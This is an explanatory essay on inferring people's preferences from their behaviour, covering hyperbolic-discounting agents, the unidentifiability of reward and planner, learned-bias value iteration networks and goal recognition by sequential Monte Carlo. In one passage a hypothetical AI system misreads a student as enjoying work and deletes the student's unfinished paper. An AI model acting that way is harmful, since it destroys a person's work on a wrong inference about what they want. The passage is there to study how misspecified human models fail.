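Alice takes the short route toward the cafe, turns off at D2 and eats a donut. This is a mistake whichever food she prefers. If she wanted a donut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking.

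To see how a Naive planner ends up there, suppose Alice values a donut at 10 and the cafe at 22, $k$ is 2 per step, and walking carries no penalty.

| Where Alice stands | Value of D2 | Value of the cafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting square | 10/11 = 0.91 | 22/15 = 1.47 |
| Two steps from D2 | 10/5 = 2.00 | 22/9 = 2.44 |
| Next to D2 | 10/3 = 3.33 | 22/7 = 3.14 |

She prefers the cafe until she is standing next to the donut store, and she doesn't see the change coming.

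Beth has the same values and impatience, but she is Sophisticated. She knows that the short route would end at D2, which is worth 0.91 from the start. D1 is worth 10/9 = 1.11, and the cafe by the detour is worth 22/19 = 1.16, so she walks the two extra steps. To an observer, her route looks as inefficient as Alice's.

If a donut is worth 10 and $k$ is 2, Alice takes her path only if the cafe is worth between about 16.7 and 23.3, and Beth takes hers only if it is worth between about 21.4 and 23.3. If the cafe were worth more, both would resist temptation and take the short route all the way. Each would go straight to D1 if it were worth less than her lower limit.

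The actual model gives each restaurant two utilities, one that the agent receives on arrival and the other one step later. An agent can then enjoy a donut and feel bad afterwards, which makes the donut more tempting when the agent is nearby. With only one utility per restaurant, no agent would take Beth's detour on this map unless $k$ were above 1.

### Two recursions that differ in one argument

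The planner consists of two functions that call each other. In the notation used so far, they are

$$\pi(a \mid s, d) \;\propto\; e^{\beta Q_d(s,a)}$$

$$Q_d(s,a) = \frac{1}{1+kd}\, R(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\, Q_{d+1}(s',a') \,\big]$$

The first is the Boltzmann rule. The second is a version of the earlier formula for action values, with each reward discounted for a delay of $d$ steps. The next action $a'$ is whatever the agent *expects* its future self to do there, and this is where the two types differ:

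- Naive: $a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s', d+1)$
- Sophisticated: $a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s', 0)$

At the start, Alice imagines herself four steps later, next to D2. She gives this imagined self a delay of 4, where the discount curve is already fairly flat, so the imagined Alice compares 0.91 with 1.47 and walks on to the cafe. Beth gives her imagined self a delay of 0, the delay that will apply when she is really there. The imagined Beth compares 3.33 with 3.14 and goes in for a donut.

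Beth still evaluates that outcome by her present preferences, because $Q$ measures delay from the present. Her foresight changes only her prediction of what she will do. To compute either agent's actual action, the observer sets $d$ to 0. In the program, the two types differ only in whether one function call contains `delay+1` or `0`.

### What the biases add to the planning

A hyperbolic planner needs a larger table because it must store separate values for each delay. The book gives the walker 11 time steps, so an ordinary planner needs values for 20 squares at 11 possible times, or 220 combinations. A hyperbolic planner also has to distinguish making a choice with, for example, five steps left from imagining that choice at the start. Counting every possible pairing of time left and delay for each square gives 1,320 combinations, six times as many. With a deadline of 100 steps, the increase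 would be about fiftyfold.

Modeling ignorance makes the table larger still. The agent now has a belief about which restaurants are open and updates it by Bayes' rule, so the choice rule and the values depend on the belief and the latest observation as well as the delay. If seeing a restaurant settles whether it is open, as in the earlier example with three cafés, one uncertain restaurant can triple the table to 3,960 entries. If all four are uncertain, the table could need up to 106,920 entries for a single starting belief.

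These numbers are still small for a computer that stores its results. Without storage, two functions that call each other repeat the same work many times. The book demonstrates this with an agent on a number line that can move left, move right or stay put. Ten moves make 59,049 sequences, but they end in only 21 places. Dynamic programming computes the value of each place once for each amount of time left, then looks it up when needed. The running time then grows polynomially with the number of states and steps instead of exponentially with the length of the plan.

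### Five unknowns on a grid

Evans and colleagues define an agent by five properties, all of them unknown to the observer:

- the utilities of the restaurants;
- the agent's prior belief about the state of the world, such as which restaurants are open;
- its type, which is Naive, Sophisticated or free of discounting;
- its discount rate $k$;
- its noise parameter, which they write as $\alpha$ and which plays the role of $\beta$.

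All of these except the type are continuous, and the utilities and beliefs each involve several numbers. The prior is uniform over a bounded range for each property. Evans and colleagues divided the continuous ranges into a finite grid and scored every combination by enumeration, so the result is exact for the grid. The planner used dynamic programming. They wrote the model in WebPPL, which can automatically invert an agent written as a program.

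### What the observer can infer from a walk

Evans and colleagues found that, under their model, either Alice's choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, she must prefer the cafe to the donut store, since she would otherwise have gone to D1, but not strongly enough to resist D2.

Beth's path has another possible explanation if the noodle shop is closed and she might not know it. Her detour passes close to the shop, so perhaps she wanted noodles, found the shop closed and continued to the cafe. The posterior therefore links her belief about whether the shop was open to how much she likes noodles. If she strongly believed it was open, her path is most plausible when she also likes noodles a lot. If she believed it was closed, her path gives no evidence of how much she likes them. The posterior also links her impatience to the value she places on the cafe. If that value is very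 high relative to $k$, she doesn't need the detour, and if it is low, the trip to the cafe is pointless.

In the most interesting case, the same agent eats at the donut chain twice and at the cafe once over three episodes, taking Beth's detour to the cafe. A closed road on one of the maps blocks that detour, and without it someone like Beth might well go straight to the nearest donut store. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the cafe, even though the agent chose donuts twice as often. A model without time inconsistency inferred that the agent prefers donuts and could explain the detour only as noise, which also made its predictions of later choices very uncertain.

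A probability of 0.59 isn't much better than even odds. It rises when the prior gives less weight to very noisy agents, because noise is the main competing explanation. So the bias model keeps the observer from becoming confident in a false conclusion, but the observer would need more than three episodes to be confident of the true one.

### Did people agree?

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judgment in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's path or Beth's. They knew that the walker had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes that suggested a preference for the cafe. They then rated four explanations of the path from 1 to 3. Alice's were that the donuts tempted her, that she wanted variety, that she preferred donuts or that the cafe was too far. Beth's were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the walk or wanted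 to try the noodle shop. The temptation explanation got the highest average rating in both groups. It was fairly easy to reach, since the earlier episodes had already shown what the walker liked and temptation was one of the listed options.

The second experiment removed the earlier episodes and the assurance that the walker was well informed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's path in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's. The researchers sorted the answers into categories that matched properties of the model, such as not knowing that D1 was open, liking D2 more than D1, or being Naive. They then compared how often people gave each explanation with how probable the observed path was under the corresponding property. For both paths, the three leading explanations were the same for people and the model.

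Temptation did worse as an explanation this time, scoring below false beliefs and plain preferences both with people and in the model. Evans and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of utilities that temptation requires. In the worked example, Beth takes her detour only if the cafe's utility is between 21.4 and 23.3, so most agents with her bias would never take it. A person who simply wanted noodles would take it under a much wider range of utilities. Bayesian inference rightly penalizes an explanation that needs such precise settings. An observer therefore needs several episodes, or independent knowledge of the person, before a bias becomes the best explanation of their behavior.

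In the third experiment, 50 people watched the three episodes and judged which restaurant the agent preferred. The cafe was chosen by 54%, which Evans and colleagues compare with the model's 0.59. Their 95% margin is 7 percentage points, so even by their figures an even split is possible. For 50 yes-or-no answers, 7 points is about one standard error, so the 95% margin should be closer to 14. Counting visits would have favored donuts, so the result is reasonable evidence that people don't just count visits, but weak evidence that they reason as the model does.

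None of the three experiments could test whether the inferred preferences were true. The researchers drew the paths themselves, as Baker and colleagues had done with their aliens, and used human judgment as the standard. They acknowledged this limitation. Their two priorities for later work were to find another standard and to apply the models to "more realistic domains".

### Agents with limited minds

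Evans and colleagues gave a talk on the model, and their slides also include results from Evans and Goodman's *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). That paper covers a different group of failings, in which people plan badly because they take shortcuts.

In one case, a hiker called John chooses between a short peak and a taller, more spectacular one that carries a small risk of disaster. He knows the risk, but he evaluates each peak by imagining a limited number of outcomes. If the risk is 1% and he imagines ten climbs, there is a 90% chance that none ends badly. If John climbs the taller peak, an observer who assumes exact planning has to conclude that he values the view enormously, while one whose hypothesis space includes this kind of sampling can conclude that he probably never considered the accident.

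Another case is someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and then puts it off for a week. Each day of delay slightly lowers the person's utility, so an exact planner would either do the work promptly or never promise. An observer who assumes exact planning therefore infers that the person's choices are very noisy and that they care little about helping. An observer who also considers Naive discounting infers that they care somewhat more about helping, though still not much.

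Evans and Goodman also modeled two kinds of shortsightedness. In simple myopia, the agent ignores all rewards after some cutoff. In the other kind, it counts later rewards but ignores the benefit of anything it might learn after the cutoff.

### The online book and the size of its problems

The book covers hyperbolic discounting and both kinds of shortsightedness, with programs that readers can edit and run in a browser. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, where Evans worked, said the book aimed to help readers build richer models of human planning. The examples show why an observer would want to model bias.

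In one example, someone has a ten-day deadline for a task and leaves it until the last possible day. Doing the work has a utility of −1 and brings a reward the next day, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. A Naive agent with a reward of 4 and $k = 2$ values working today at −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working tomorrow at −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so it waits. The next day it makes the same comparison and waits again. On the last possible day it can no longer put the work off, and it does the task because working is still slightly better than giving up.

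The book compares two observers watching this happen. With two days left, the observer that assumes optimal planning gives a probability of only 0.005 that the person will do the work at the last minute, while the one that allows for discounting gives about 0.2. When the person does finish, the first observer concludes that the task matters a great deal and that the person is extremely erratic. The second raises its estimate of the reward but hardly changes its estimate of how erratic the person is.

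The second observer considers 200 agents, one for each combination of eight rewards, five noise levels and five discount rates. Each agent has two choices a day for less than two weeks.

In another example, an agent chooses between chocolate, which it knows, and an unknown option that has a 30% chance of being champagne (worth 20) and is otherwise worth nothing. The agent takes the chocolate. If it will make only two choices, this is sensible as long as chocolate is worth more than 9.2. If it will make nine, it could benefit from finding champagne for longer, so an optimal agent would take the chocolate only if it were worth more than 15.9. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the chocolate whenever it is worth more than 6, however many choices remain. An observer who assumes optimal planning therefore infers a stronger preference for chocolate the more choices remain, when the agent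 may just not be thinking ahead. This inference uses 21 possible values for chocolate and six possible cutoffs, or 126 shortsighted agents.

Shortsightedness reduces the computation needed for planning, whereas hyperbolic discounting increases it. An agent that looks five steps ahead needs only a five-step plan, which it recomputes as it goes, and the book recommends this kind of planning partly because it is fast. This speed helps an observer who already knows the person is shortsighted, but an observer trying to find out must also score far-sighted agents, whose plans take most of the computing time.

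One stated goal in the talk was to build flexible models of bias "while maintaining tractability". According to the book, the time needed to solve even the simplest POMDPs exactly grows exponentially or worse with the size of the problem, and dynamic programming "helps but does not tame the beast". The program that compares optimal and shortsighted agents on a two-option gambling task stops at eight rounds and comes with a warning that it takes a while to run. The source of a chapter about searching for a restaurant contains a leftover note with a complaint that the toy map is too small and a question about why the shortsighted agent is so slow. The plan for the book also included chapters on inference techniques, but the pages on dynamic programming and reinforcement learning methods are still one-line stubs from March 2016.

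### A separate edit for every bias

Each of these biases is a change that a researcher made to a planner by hand.

| Bias | Change to the planner | Effect on the computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False beliefs | Start from an inaccurate prior | Planning over beliefs, with a new solution for each prior |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Multiply each reward by $1/(1+kd)$ | Separate values for every delay |
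| Naive or Sophisticated type | Pass $d+1$ or 0 to the imagined future self | Two types to score |
| Ignoring distant rewards | Stop counting rewards at a cutoff | Shorter plans, recomputed at each step |
| Ignoring distant information | Stop updating imagined beliefs at a cutoff | Fewer beliefs to plan over |
| Neglecting rare events | Replace an exact average with a few samples | An average over the samples the agent might have drawn |

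Most of these edits take only a line or two. Evans and colleagues present this as a strength of writing agents as programs, and it is one for a researcher who knows which bias to look for. But the edits affect different parts of the planner, including the prior, the weight on rewards and the model of the future self, so an observer has no general setting for bias to vary to discover a new one. *What are biases anyway*, a 2021 Alignment Forum post, reports the same experience from building toy agents, finding that the things people call biases correspond to very different types of mathematical objects and that none of the toy examples seemed very universal.

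The book gives examples of systematic errors that its agents can't make. People forget passwords, make mistakes in long division and lose track of restaurants they passed a few days earlier. Its formal definition of an agent includes utilities, noise, a starting belief, a discount rate, a type and a cutoff, but no term for memory or arithmetic. If a person wandered around the map because they had forgotten where the cafe was, the observer would have to attribute the wandering to temptation, shortsightedness, a false belief or noise.

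## Learning the bias instead of writing it by hand

An observer who considers only the wrong biases can do worse than one who assumes plain noise. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. This is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An observer who considers hyperbolic discounting but not the planning fallacy will try to explain the student's behavior by discounting.

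As an invented example, suppose a night of writing has disutility $c$, the student can do it tonight or tomorrow, and the benefit comes on the day of the deadline either way. A Naive discounter with $k = 1$ per day weighs the work at $c$ if they do it tonight and $c/2$ if they do it tomorrow, so they put off anything unpleasant. But this student works tonight. An observer who assumes the student is a Naive discounter has to conclude that $c$ is zero or negative, meaning the student doesn't mind long nights of writing or even enjoys them. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that deletes the unfinished paper so that the student can enjoy rewriting it.

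An observer who assumed noise and no discounting wouldn't make this mistake. The night would carry the same penalty on either day, so the observer could infer nothing about $c$ from the early start. The observer would remain uncertain whether the student had wanted to finish earlier or later than they did.

Checking the model's predictions doesn't reliably catch such errors, as Steinhardt and Evans explained in a 2017 essay. In their example, someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of the days. A model with the correct goal and a small mistake about how the person plans could easily score lower. A completely wrong account of someone's values loses less predictive accuracy as the plan gets longer.

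They also point to errors that no list of biases would cover. If the observer wrongly thinks a person could have taken some action, the observer may infer that the person strongly wanted to avoid it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) raise the worry that small errors in the human model could lead to catastrophic errors in the inferred reward. The simulations by Chan and colleagues were more encouraging, since modeling the right kind of bias often helped even at the wrong strength. But that requires the right kind to be on the list of candidate biases. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the bias from data instead of choosing it from a list.

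### A planner that ignores the reward

There is a proof that data alone can't be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which can be any function that turns a reward function into a policy. All of the person's biases are in $p$. They also give the observer complete knowledge of the person's policy $\pi$, so there is nothing left to learn from watching. The observer then looks for a pair with

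$$p(R) = \pi$$

For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, some planner satisfies this equation. One example is the planner $p$ that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. Behavior alone therefore rules out no reward function.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such degenerate pairs. Applied to the person who walks to the library in the T-maze, they look like this:

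| Planner | Reward function | The person this describes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always returns this walk | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and walks there anyway |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move the person makes, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move the person makes, 0 for any other | Hates every step and always picks the worst option |

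All three predict the walk perfectly. This unidentifiability is worse than the kind Ng and Russell found, because watching the agent in more environments may not help an observer who doesn't know how it plans.

When many explanations fit the behavior, the usual response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Applying a pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy and takes very little extra code, so no pair that fits the behavior can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs are only slightly longer than the policy, so they are close to the minimum. Flipping the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite also takes very little code, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

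The weaker part of the argument is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, which must be true for simplicity to favor the wrong answer. They argue that a sensible account has to specify the strength of every bias, including why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgments, so behavior alone doesn't determine these details. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. The sign-flip result is a serious problem even without the conjecture.

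Assumptions about what people want or how they plan can get around the result, but they cannot come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They think people must share some, because people constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree.

Looking inside the agent might also help. In their example, Alice holds a full house at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and call because she thinks her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence convinces her that he has four tens. The call is the same in both cases, but someone who could read the procedure in Alice's head, and knew what each part stood for, might see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

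None of this depends on the cost of computation. An observer with a free and instantaneous planner would have the same problem.

### The assumptions Shah and colleagues made

Their first assumption is that a person plans the same way in similar environments. In an interview with Filan (2020), Shah admitted he had no formal definition of this, because a planner with a separate rule for every map is technically still one planner. In the code, they implemented the assumption by using a single neural network for all the maps and relying on the tendency of such networks to learn simple rules.

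This still doesn't rule out the sign flip, since a person could pursue the opposite of what they want on every map. Shah and colleagues therefore added one of two assumptions.

One assumption is that the person is close to optimal. They built this in by training the network to plan optimally before training it on biased behavior. How close this keeps the network to optimal planning depends on details such as the length of training. When Filan suggested penalizing the distance from an optimal planner instead, Shah agreed that this seemed better and said that starting from optimality was just the first idea that came to mind.

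The other is that the observer knows the person's rewards in some tasks and can learn the bias from those. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter who writes down a real person's reward function has already made assumptions about that person's biases. Filan mentioned a technique from economics, paying people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give exactly twice the chance of winning as one, so they should be worth exactly twice as much. This works for people who weigh probabilities correctly, but misjudging probabilities is one of the biases a model may need to capture.

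### Value iteration as a neural network

To learn a planner, the observer needs one with adjustable parts. Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built such a planner from the components of an image-recognition network. On a grid, it works as follows:

1. A few layers turn a picture of the map into a reward for each square.
2. For each action, a filter of 3 by 3 weights slides over the map and adds up the weighted rewards and values of each square and its eight neighbors. The result is the value of that action at each square.
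3. Each square keeps its highest action value as its new value.
4. The network repeats steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then turns the action values at the agent's position into a probability for each action.

Steps 2 and 3 are a sweep of value iteration, with the filter weights in place of the discounted transition probabilities. Suppose a move to the right succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise slips up or down, with no discounting. The filter for "right" then has 0.8 on the square to the right, 0.1 on each of the squares above and below, and 0 elsewhere. An overconfident person might plan as if the weights were 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02. Training can move the weights to these values without anyone writing a rule for overconfidence.

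The network can be trained with backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, because every step is differentiable. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each weight or reward would affect the predicted actions. Tamar and colleagues trained the network on optimal routes and tested it on new maps. On 28-by-28 grids, the network reached the goal without hitting an obstacle 97% of the time, compared with 74% and 77% for two image networks with no built-in planning.

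The network was less well suited to the experiment that followed, in which Shah and colleagues used ten iterations on 14-by-14 grids. In one set of tests, Tamar and colleagues had used ten for 8-by-8 maps and 20 for 16-by-16 maps. As in the T-maze, values spread one square per iteration, so ten iterations can't carry them across a 14-by-14 grid. Shah told Filan that the network was probably too short to carry out value iteration exactly. At one point the network was learning so badly that Shah worked out by hand what its weights should be, and found that it couldn't represent them. Adding an extra layer for the rewards fixed much of the problem.

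Gradient descent changes all 196 rewards at once in whatever direction improves the fit, so the observer doesn't have to score $10^{196}$ reward functions or ten settings of every bias. The network still has to plan at every training step, and planning takes about as much computation as before. Ten sweeps that each use nine squares need about as many multiplications as the thirty sweeps with three outcomes in the earlier worked count.

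### Two ways of fitting the bias

Shah and colleagues measured the fit by the probability that the network assigned to the demonstrator's actions. They could improve the fit by adjusting only the planner, only the rewards, or both. Their two algorithms combine these steps differently.

Algorithm 1 trains the planner on 7,000 maps for which the observer knows both the rewards and the demonstrator's policy. It then keeps the planner fixed and infers the rewards on 1,000 other maps.

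Algorithm 2 is given 8,000 policies and no rewards. It first simulates an optimal agent on 7,000 random maps and trains the planner to imitate that agent. It then uses the planner to make initial estimates of the rewards behind the 8,000 policies, and finally adjusts the planner and the reward estimates together.

The demonstrators were simulated agents on maps with seven rewarding or punishing squares, where a move could slip sideways. Five of the six basic agents had a bias: naive hyperbolic discounting, sophisticated hyperbolic discounting, shortsightedness, overconfidence that moves would succeed, or underconfidence that they would. The sixth was optimal. Each also had a noisy version that followed the Boltzmann rule, for twelve agents in all.

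The researchers scored an inferred reward function by planning optimally with it and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. Shah told Filan that the score depends mostly on finding the most rewarding square. An observer can therefore score well and still be quite wrong about everything else the agent cares about.

They compared the algorithms with two common assumptions, that the agent is optimal and that it is Boltzmann-rational. To keep the comparison fair, they trained the same kind of network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann-rational agent, rather than using exact planners, and then inferred the rewards through it. Separately, they replaced the network with an exact planner for an optimal agent to measure how much the approximation worsened the results.

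### Was the benefit really "dwarfed"?

According to the abstract, learning the planner can improve inference, but the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner "dwarfed" this benefit. The main evidence comes from the optimal demonstrator, for which the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, compared with 86.9% for Algorithm 1 and 86.2% for Algorithm 2.

The last figure, 86.2%, seems to belong not to Algorithm 2 but to a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and the rewards. The paper defines Algorithm 2 as starting near optimality and adjusting both jointly, and the full results give that version 88.5% on the optimal demonstrator. In either case, the approximation lowers the result by about ten points or more.

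The averages over all twelve demonstrators look very different from the result for the optimal one. The first two columns below are averages of the paper's results for the six noise-free and the six noisy demonstrators.

| Method | Noise-free agents | Noisy agents | All twelve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm 1 (some known rewards) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Algorithm 2 (starts near optimality) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
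| Network, assumes Boltzmann noise | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network, assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Exact planner, assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Both learned planners beat the exact one by more than 14 points on the overall average, so "dwarfed" can't be right in general. It does hold for the noise-free agents, where the exact planner did about nine points better even though its assumption was false for five of the six, and learning the bias gained almost nothing over a network that assumed optimality.

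The exact planner failed on noisy agents because it assumed that agents make no random errors. For two of them, it recovered only 8.7% of the reward. This failure is a weak argument for learning biases, since the usual remedy is to add the Boltzmann rule to the exact planner, and the paper doesn't include that comparison. Shah told Filan that someone who simply assumed a Boltzmann-rational person wouldn't need the network and would do better than the network baseline. As a rough guess, if an exact planner added the same nine points to that baseline's 79.7%, it would reach about 89%, about the same as Algorithm 1. On that guess, the loss from approximating the planner roughly cancels the benefit of learning the bias.

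The test also left little for a learned bias to improve. The exact planner wrongly assumed that the agents were optimal, but it still recovered 96% or more from four of the five biased, noise-free agents. Their biases changed the route but seldom made it unclear which square was best. The planner recovered 87.5% from the fifth, a shortsighted agent that may never head for a large, distant reward.

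Algorithm 1 showed the clearest gains on the two noisy hyperbolic discounters, where it recovered 98.5% and 98.8%, compared with 77.3% and 74.5% for the network that assumed Boltzmann noise. Algorithm 2, which doesn't use known rewards, did no better than the Boltzmann network on average for this pair, so the gain depended on having thousands of examples with known rewards. For the other agents, known rewards helped less than Shah had expected, and Algorithm 2 did better than Algorithm 1 on the overconfident agents.

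Shah and colleagues also ran Algorithm 2 without the optimal starting point, and the problem described by the impossibility result occurred in practice. This joint version recovered 2.6% of the reward, about what an arbitrary reward function would earn. Yet it predicted the demonstrators' actions when the walls moved better than any other method, with an average accuracy of 69%, compared with 61% for the version that started near optimality. The exact planner predicted only 24% of the actions, although it recovered the most reward from noise-free agents. Several moves are often equally good, so no method could get close to 100%. Choosing among these methods by predictive accuracy would have meant picking one of the worst at inferring what the agents wanted, much as Steinhardt and Evans had feared.

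Oddly, the 2.6% is identical for all twelve demonstrators. This would make sense if the inferred rewards hardly changed with the demonstrators' behavior, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

In the experiment, the network could learn a distorted idea of how moves work only if the distortion was the same on every map. Filan objected that many human biases involve getting the facts of a particular situation wrong, and Shah agreed that the method doesn't capture this. For example, someone who walks to a café without knowing that it is closed would still mislead the observer. Shah and colleagues recommended a compromise between learning everything from data and using what psychologists already know about human biases.

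### Learned planners that see further

They also expected their algorithms to improve along with learned planners, which have improved a great deal. Later researchers found several reasons why the original network struggles.

A value iteration network uses the same filters at every square, so it cannot directly represent that a wall blocks a move. Tamar and colleagues found that their network compensated by giving obstacles very negative rewards. *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners* (2021) reports that the network never fully learns to rule out impossible moves and often gets stuck at a square.

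Longer plans also make training harder. *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation* (2022) points out that backpropagation has to go back through every sweep, so both the plan and its gradient take more computation as the horizon grows. Implicit differentiation computes the gradient from the final, converged values, without going back through the sweeps.

In *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the original network's success rate in mazes 35 squares wide fell to zero when the route took more than 60 steps, even with up to 600 layers. Their first main change was to compute a separate filter for each square from the surrounding map, so a wall can change what a move does. The second was to add error signals at intermediate layers during training, which keeps the signal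 from fading on its way back through the network. With 5,000 layers, the new network found routes of up to 1,800 steps in mazes of 100 by 100 squares, and it succeeded nearly every time on the smaller mazes.

These three papers are about finding routes, so they don't show how much better Shah and colleagues' algorithms would do with a newer planner. A more accurate network could recover much of the roughly ten points lost to the approximation, but it would also need some of the computation that the short network avoided. By the earlier way of counting, 5,000 sweeps of a 100-by-100 map take about 25,000 times as much arithmetic as ten sweeps of a 14-by-14 map, and training repeats this at every step. The observer would still need known rewards or a starting point near optimality, because a planner whose output doesn't depend on the reward can fit the behavior just as well with 5,000 layers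 as with ten.

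## Planning only as far as the observed behavior: sequential Monte Carlo

Value iteration and value iteration networks compute the best move from every square of the map. An observer who has watched a single walk needs much less, because the walk passes through a few dozen states and the observer only has to know how well each step served each possible goal. A reasonable route from the person's position to each goal is often enough to judge this.

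### Recognizing a plan with an ordinary planner

Researchers in automated planning already worked this way before Evans and colleagues built their biased agents. Classical planners, the standard programs in that field, look for one efficient sequence of actions from a given start to a given goal. They use a heuristic, a quick estimate of the remaining distance, to pick promising states and can often ignore nearly all the others.

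Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, used such a planner to infer goals. For each possible goal, their method compares the cost of the lowest-cost plan with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed actions in order. If they are equal, the goal remains a candidate. In one example, an agent is rearranging lettered blocks to spell *year*, *yeast* or *tray*, each of which takes at least 14 moves. The observer sees it take T off A, take R off E and pick up T. Only *tray* can be spelled in 14 moves that include those three, so *tray* is the inferred goal.

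This test has no tolerance for error, since one wasted move eliminates the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), therefore replaced it with a probability. Write $c(g,O)$ for the cost of the cheapest plan for goal $g$ that includes the observed actions $O$, and $c(g,\bar{O})$ for the cheapest plan that doesn't. Then

$$P(O \mid g) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta\,[\,c(g,O)\, -\, c(g,\bar{O})\,]}}$$

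In the T-maze, the person has gone up and then right. Reaching the café that way takes five steps in total, compared with three when turning left. With $\beta = 1$, the observed moves have a probability of $1/(1+e^2)$, or 0.12, if the goal is the café, and 1 if it is the library, because every route to the library includes them. Starting from even odds, the posterior probability of the library is 0.89. The earlier calculation, which needed values for every square under both goals, gave 0.88.

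The method calls a planner twice per goal and works with any classical planner. Ramírez and Geffner contrast this with the approach of Baker and colleagues, which has to compute and store a value for every action, state and goal. Finding the best plan can still be slow. With 20 possible words and every move observed, an optimal planner took 35 minutes to solve the 40 planning problems. A fast planner that accepts the first plan it finds took 53 seconds, but the true word was among its top guesses in only 73% of cases, compared with 100% for the optimal planner. In another test, where the observer had to infer a hacker's goal, the fast planner took 6 seconds instead of 3 minutes and lost no accuracy.

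This version assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that everyone knows the starting state. Ramírez and Geffner (2011), in *Goal Recognition over POMDPs*, extended the approach to agents who see only part of the state and whose actions have uncertain effects. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) still uses the same basic idea, inferring goals by comparing the cost of the best plan with the cost of the best plan that contains the observed actions.

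This approach fails, however, when someone makes an irreversible mistake. Suppose a person steps outside for the newspaper, meaning to come back in for breakfast, and the door locks behind them. No plan leads to breakfast any more, so the observer assigns that goal an infinite cost and zero probability, even though it explains everything the person did.

### An agent that plans a little and then acts

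Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, dealt with both the cost and the irreversible mistakes by changing the modeled agent. Their agent doesn't finish planning before it moves. It goes through a cycle:

1. Draw a random budget, which is the largest number of states the next search may examine.
2. Search toward the goal until the search reaches it or the budget runs out.
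3. Follow the resulting partial plan.
4. When the plan ends, or the world turns out differently than expected, return to step 1.

The budget has a negative binomial distribution. With the settings used in most of the experiments, the agent behaves as if it had a 5% chance of wanting to stop before each new state and gave up the second time this happened. The average budget is 38 states. About one search in eight examines ten states or fewer, and about one in thirty examines more than 100.

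The search is a noisy version of A\*, a standard algorithm that always examines the state with the lowest estimated total cost next. That estimate is $f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$, the cost of getting to state $s$ plus the heuristic distance from there to the goal. The modeled agent picks a state at random instead, with probability

$$P(s) \;\propto\; e^{-f(s,g)/\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ (which isn't a discount factor here) sets the amount of noise. At the usual setting of 0.1, a state that looks one step worse than another is about 22,000 times less likely to be next. Most of this agent's mistakes therefore come from stopping early and from trusting a heuristic that ignores obstacles.

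The agent may plan badly, but it follows its plan exactly. A Boltzmann-rational agent instead plans perfectly and then makes random, independent errors when it acts. One bad search by the agent here can produce a long run of bad steps, which is closer to how people go wrong. The agent also differs from Evans and Goodman's shortsighted agents, which ignore all rewards after a cutoff. If the only reward on the map lies past the cutoff, those agents have nothing to aim for, while this one can still follow a heuristic.

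### Inferring goals with particles

Exact inference would have to add up the probabilities of every series of partial plans the agent might have made. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead, a type of approximate inference that carries a weighted set of sampled hypotheses, called particles, and updates it with each observation. In their algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), each particle holds a goal and a partial plan. The initial goals come from the prior, and each new observation triggers up to four operations:

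- Extension. If a particle's plan already covers the current step, no planning is necessary. Otherwise the planner runs once, with a new random budget, and adds to the plan.
- Reweighting. The algorithm multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of the observation if the agent had followed that particle's plan.
- Resampling. When a few particles hold most of the weight, copies of them replace the lightest ones.
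- Rejuvenation. Some particles get a chance to switch to a goal near the agent's current position, or to replan from around the moment when their plan stopped matching the agent's path. The algorithm accepts or rejects each change by a rule that keeps the posterior correct.

The probability of a goal is the total weight of the particles that hold it.

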